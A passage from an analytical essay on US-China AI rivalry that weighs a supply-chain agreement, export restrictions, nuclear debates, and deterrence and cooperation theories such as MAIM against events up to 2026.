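Smaller countries have mostly tried to secure a place in another country's supply chain. By mid-November the United States and nine other states had signed an agreement on supply chains for AI. Asked about it, China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive" circles and said AI should belong to all humanity (曾, in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Like the cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose, the agreement gives members access that outsiders may lack, but a supply agreement need not set any standards for military AI.

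Governments can also lose such access. After returning from Shenzhen, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. A government that had counted on hosting American AI, as the United Arab Emirates has, could see this as a reason not to depend on Washington. Deciding to build a nuclear weapon would be a much bigger step. The nuclear debates in Seoul, Tokyo, Warsaw and Riyadh are still about nuclear-armed neighbours and whether allies can be relied on, and AI comes up mostly as something to buy.

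### How well the theories fit

The rivalry between the United States and China is closer to a game in which each side would slow down if it trusted the other than to a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and neglect safety whatever the other does. American companies have raced, but OpenAI stopped training its best models for a time while China was still competing, and both governments opened talks without first resolving who was ahead. The need for trust also explains why the talks are so modest, since neither government can check that the other has slowed down.

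Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a council panel that China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, VOA reported. Rough equality made agreement easier during SALT, but American and Chinese leaders can still hope to win the AI race, whereas by 1972 neither superpower expected to win the missile race.

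There is less evidence that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said what stage of AI research would provoke an attack. They have instead announced an incident channel, without publicly threatening any bombing.

The absence of an AI-driven nuclear programme is weaker evidence than the absence of a war over AI, because a programme is harder to detect. A missile strike on a data centre would be obvious within hours. A government that decided in 2025 to build a bomb because it feared American or Chinese AI might still be drawing up plans, and if it started with a civilian enrichment plant, outsiders could easily think the plant was only for energy.

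Three fairly calm years are also weak evidence about what comes next, because in Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation can last while AGI is far off and still collapse as it gets close. American and Chinese leaders have made their promises while their countries trade chips and minerals and plan further summits. They have not yet faced a time when one side believed the other was about to build AGI.
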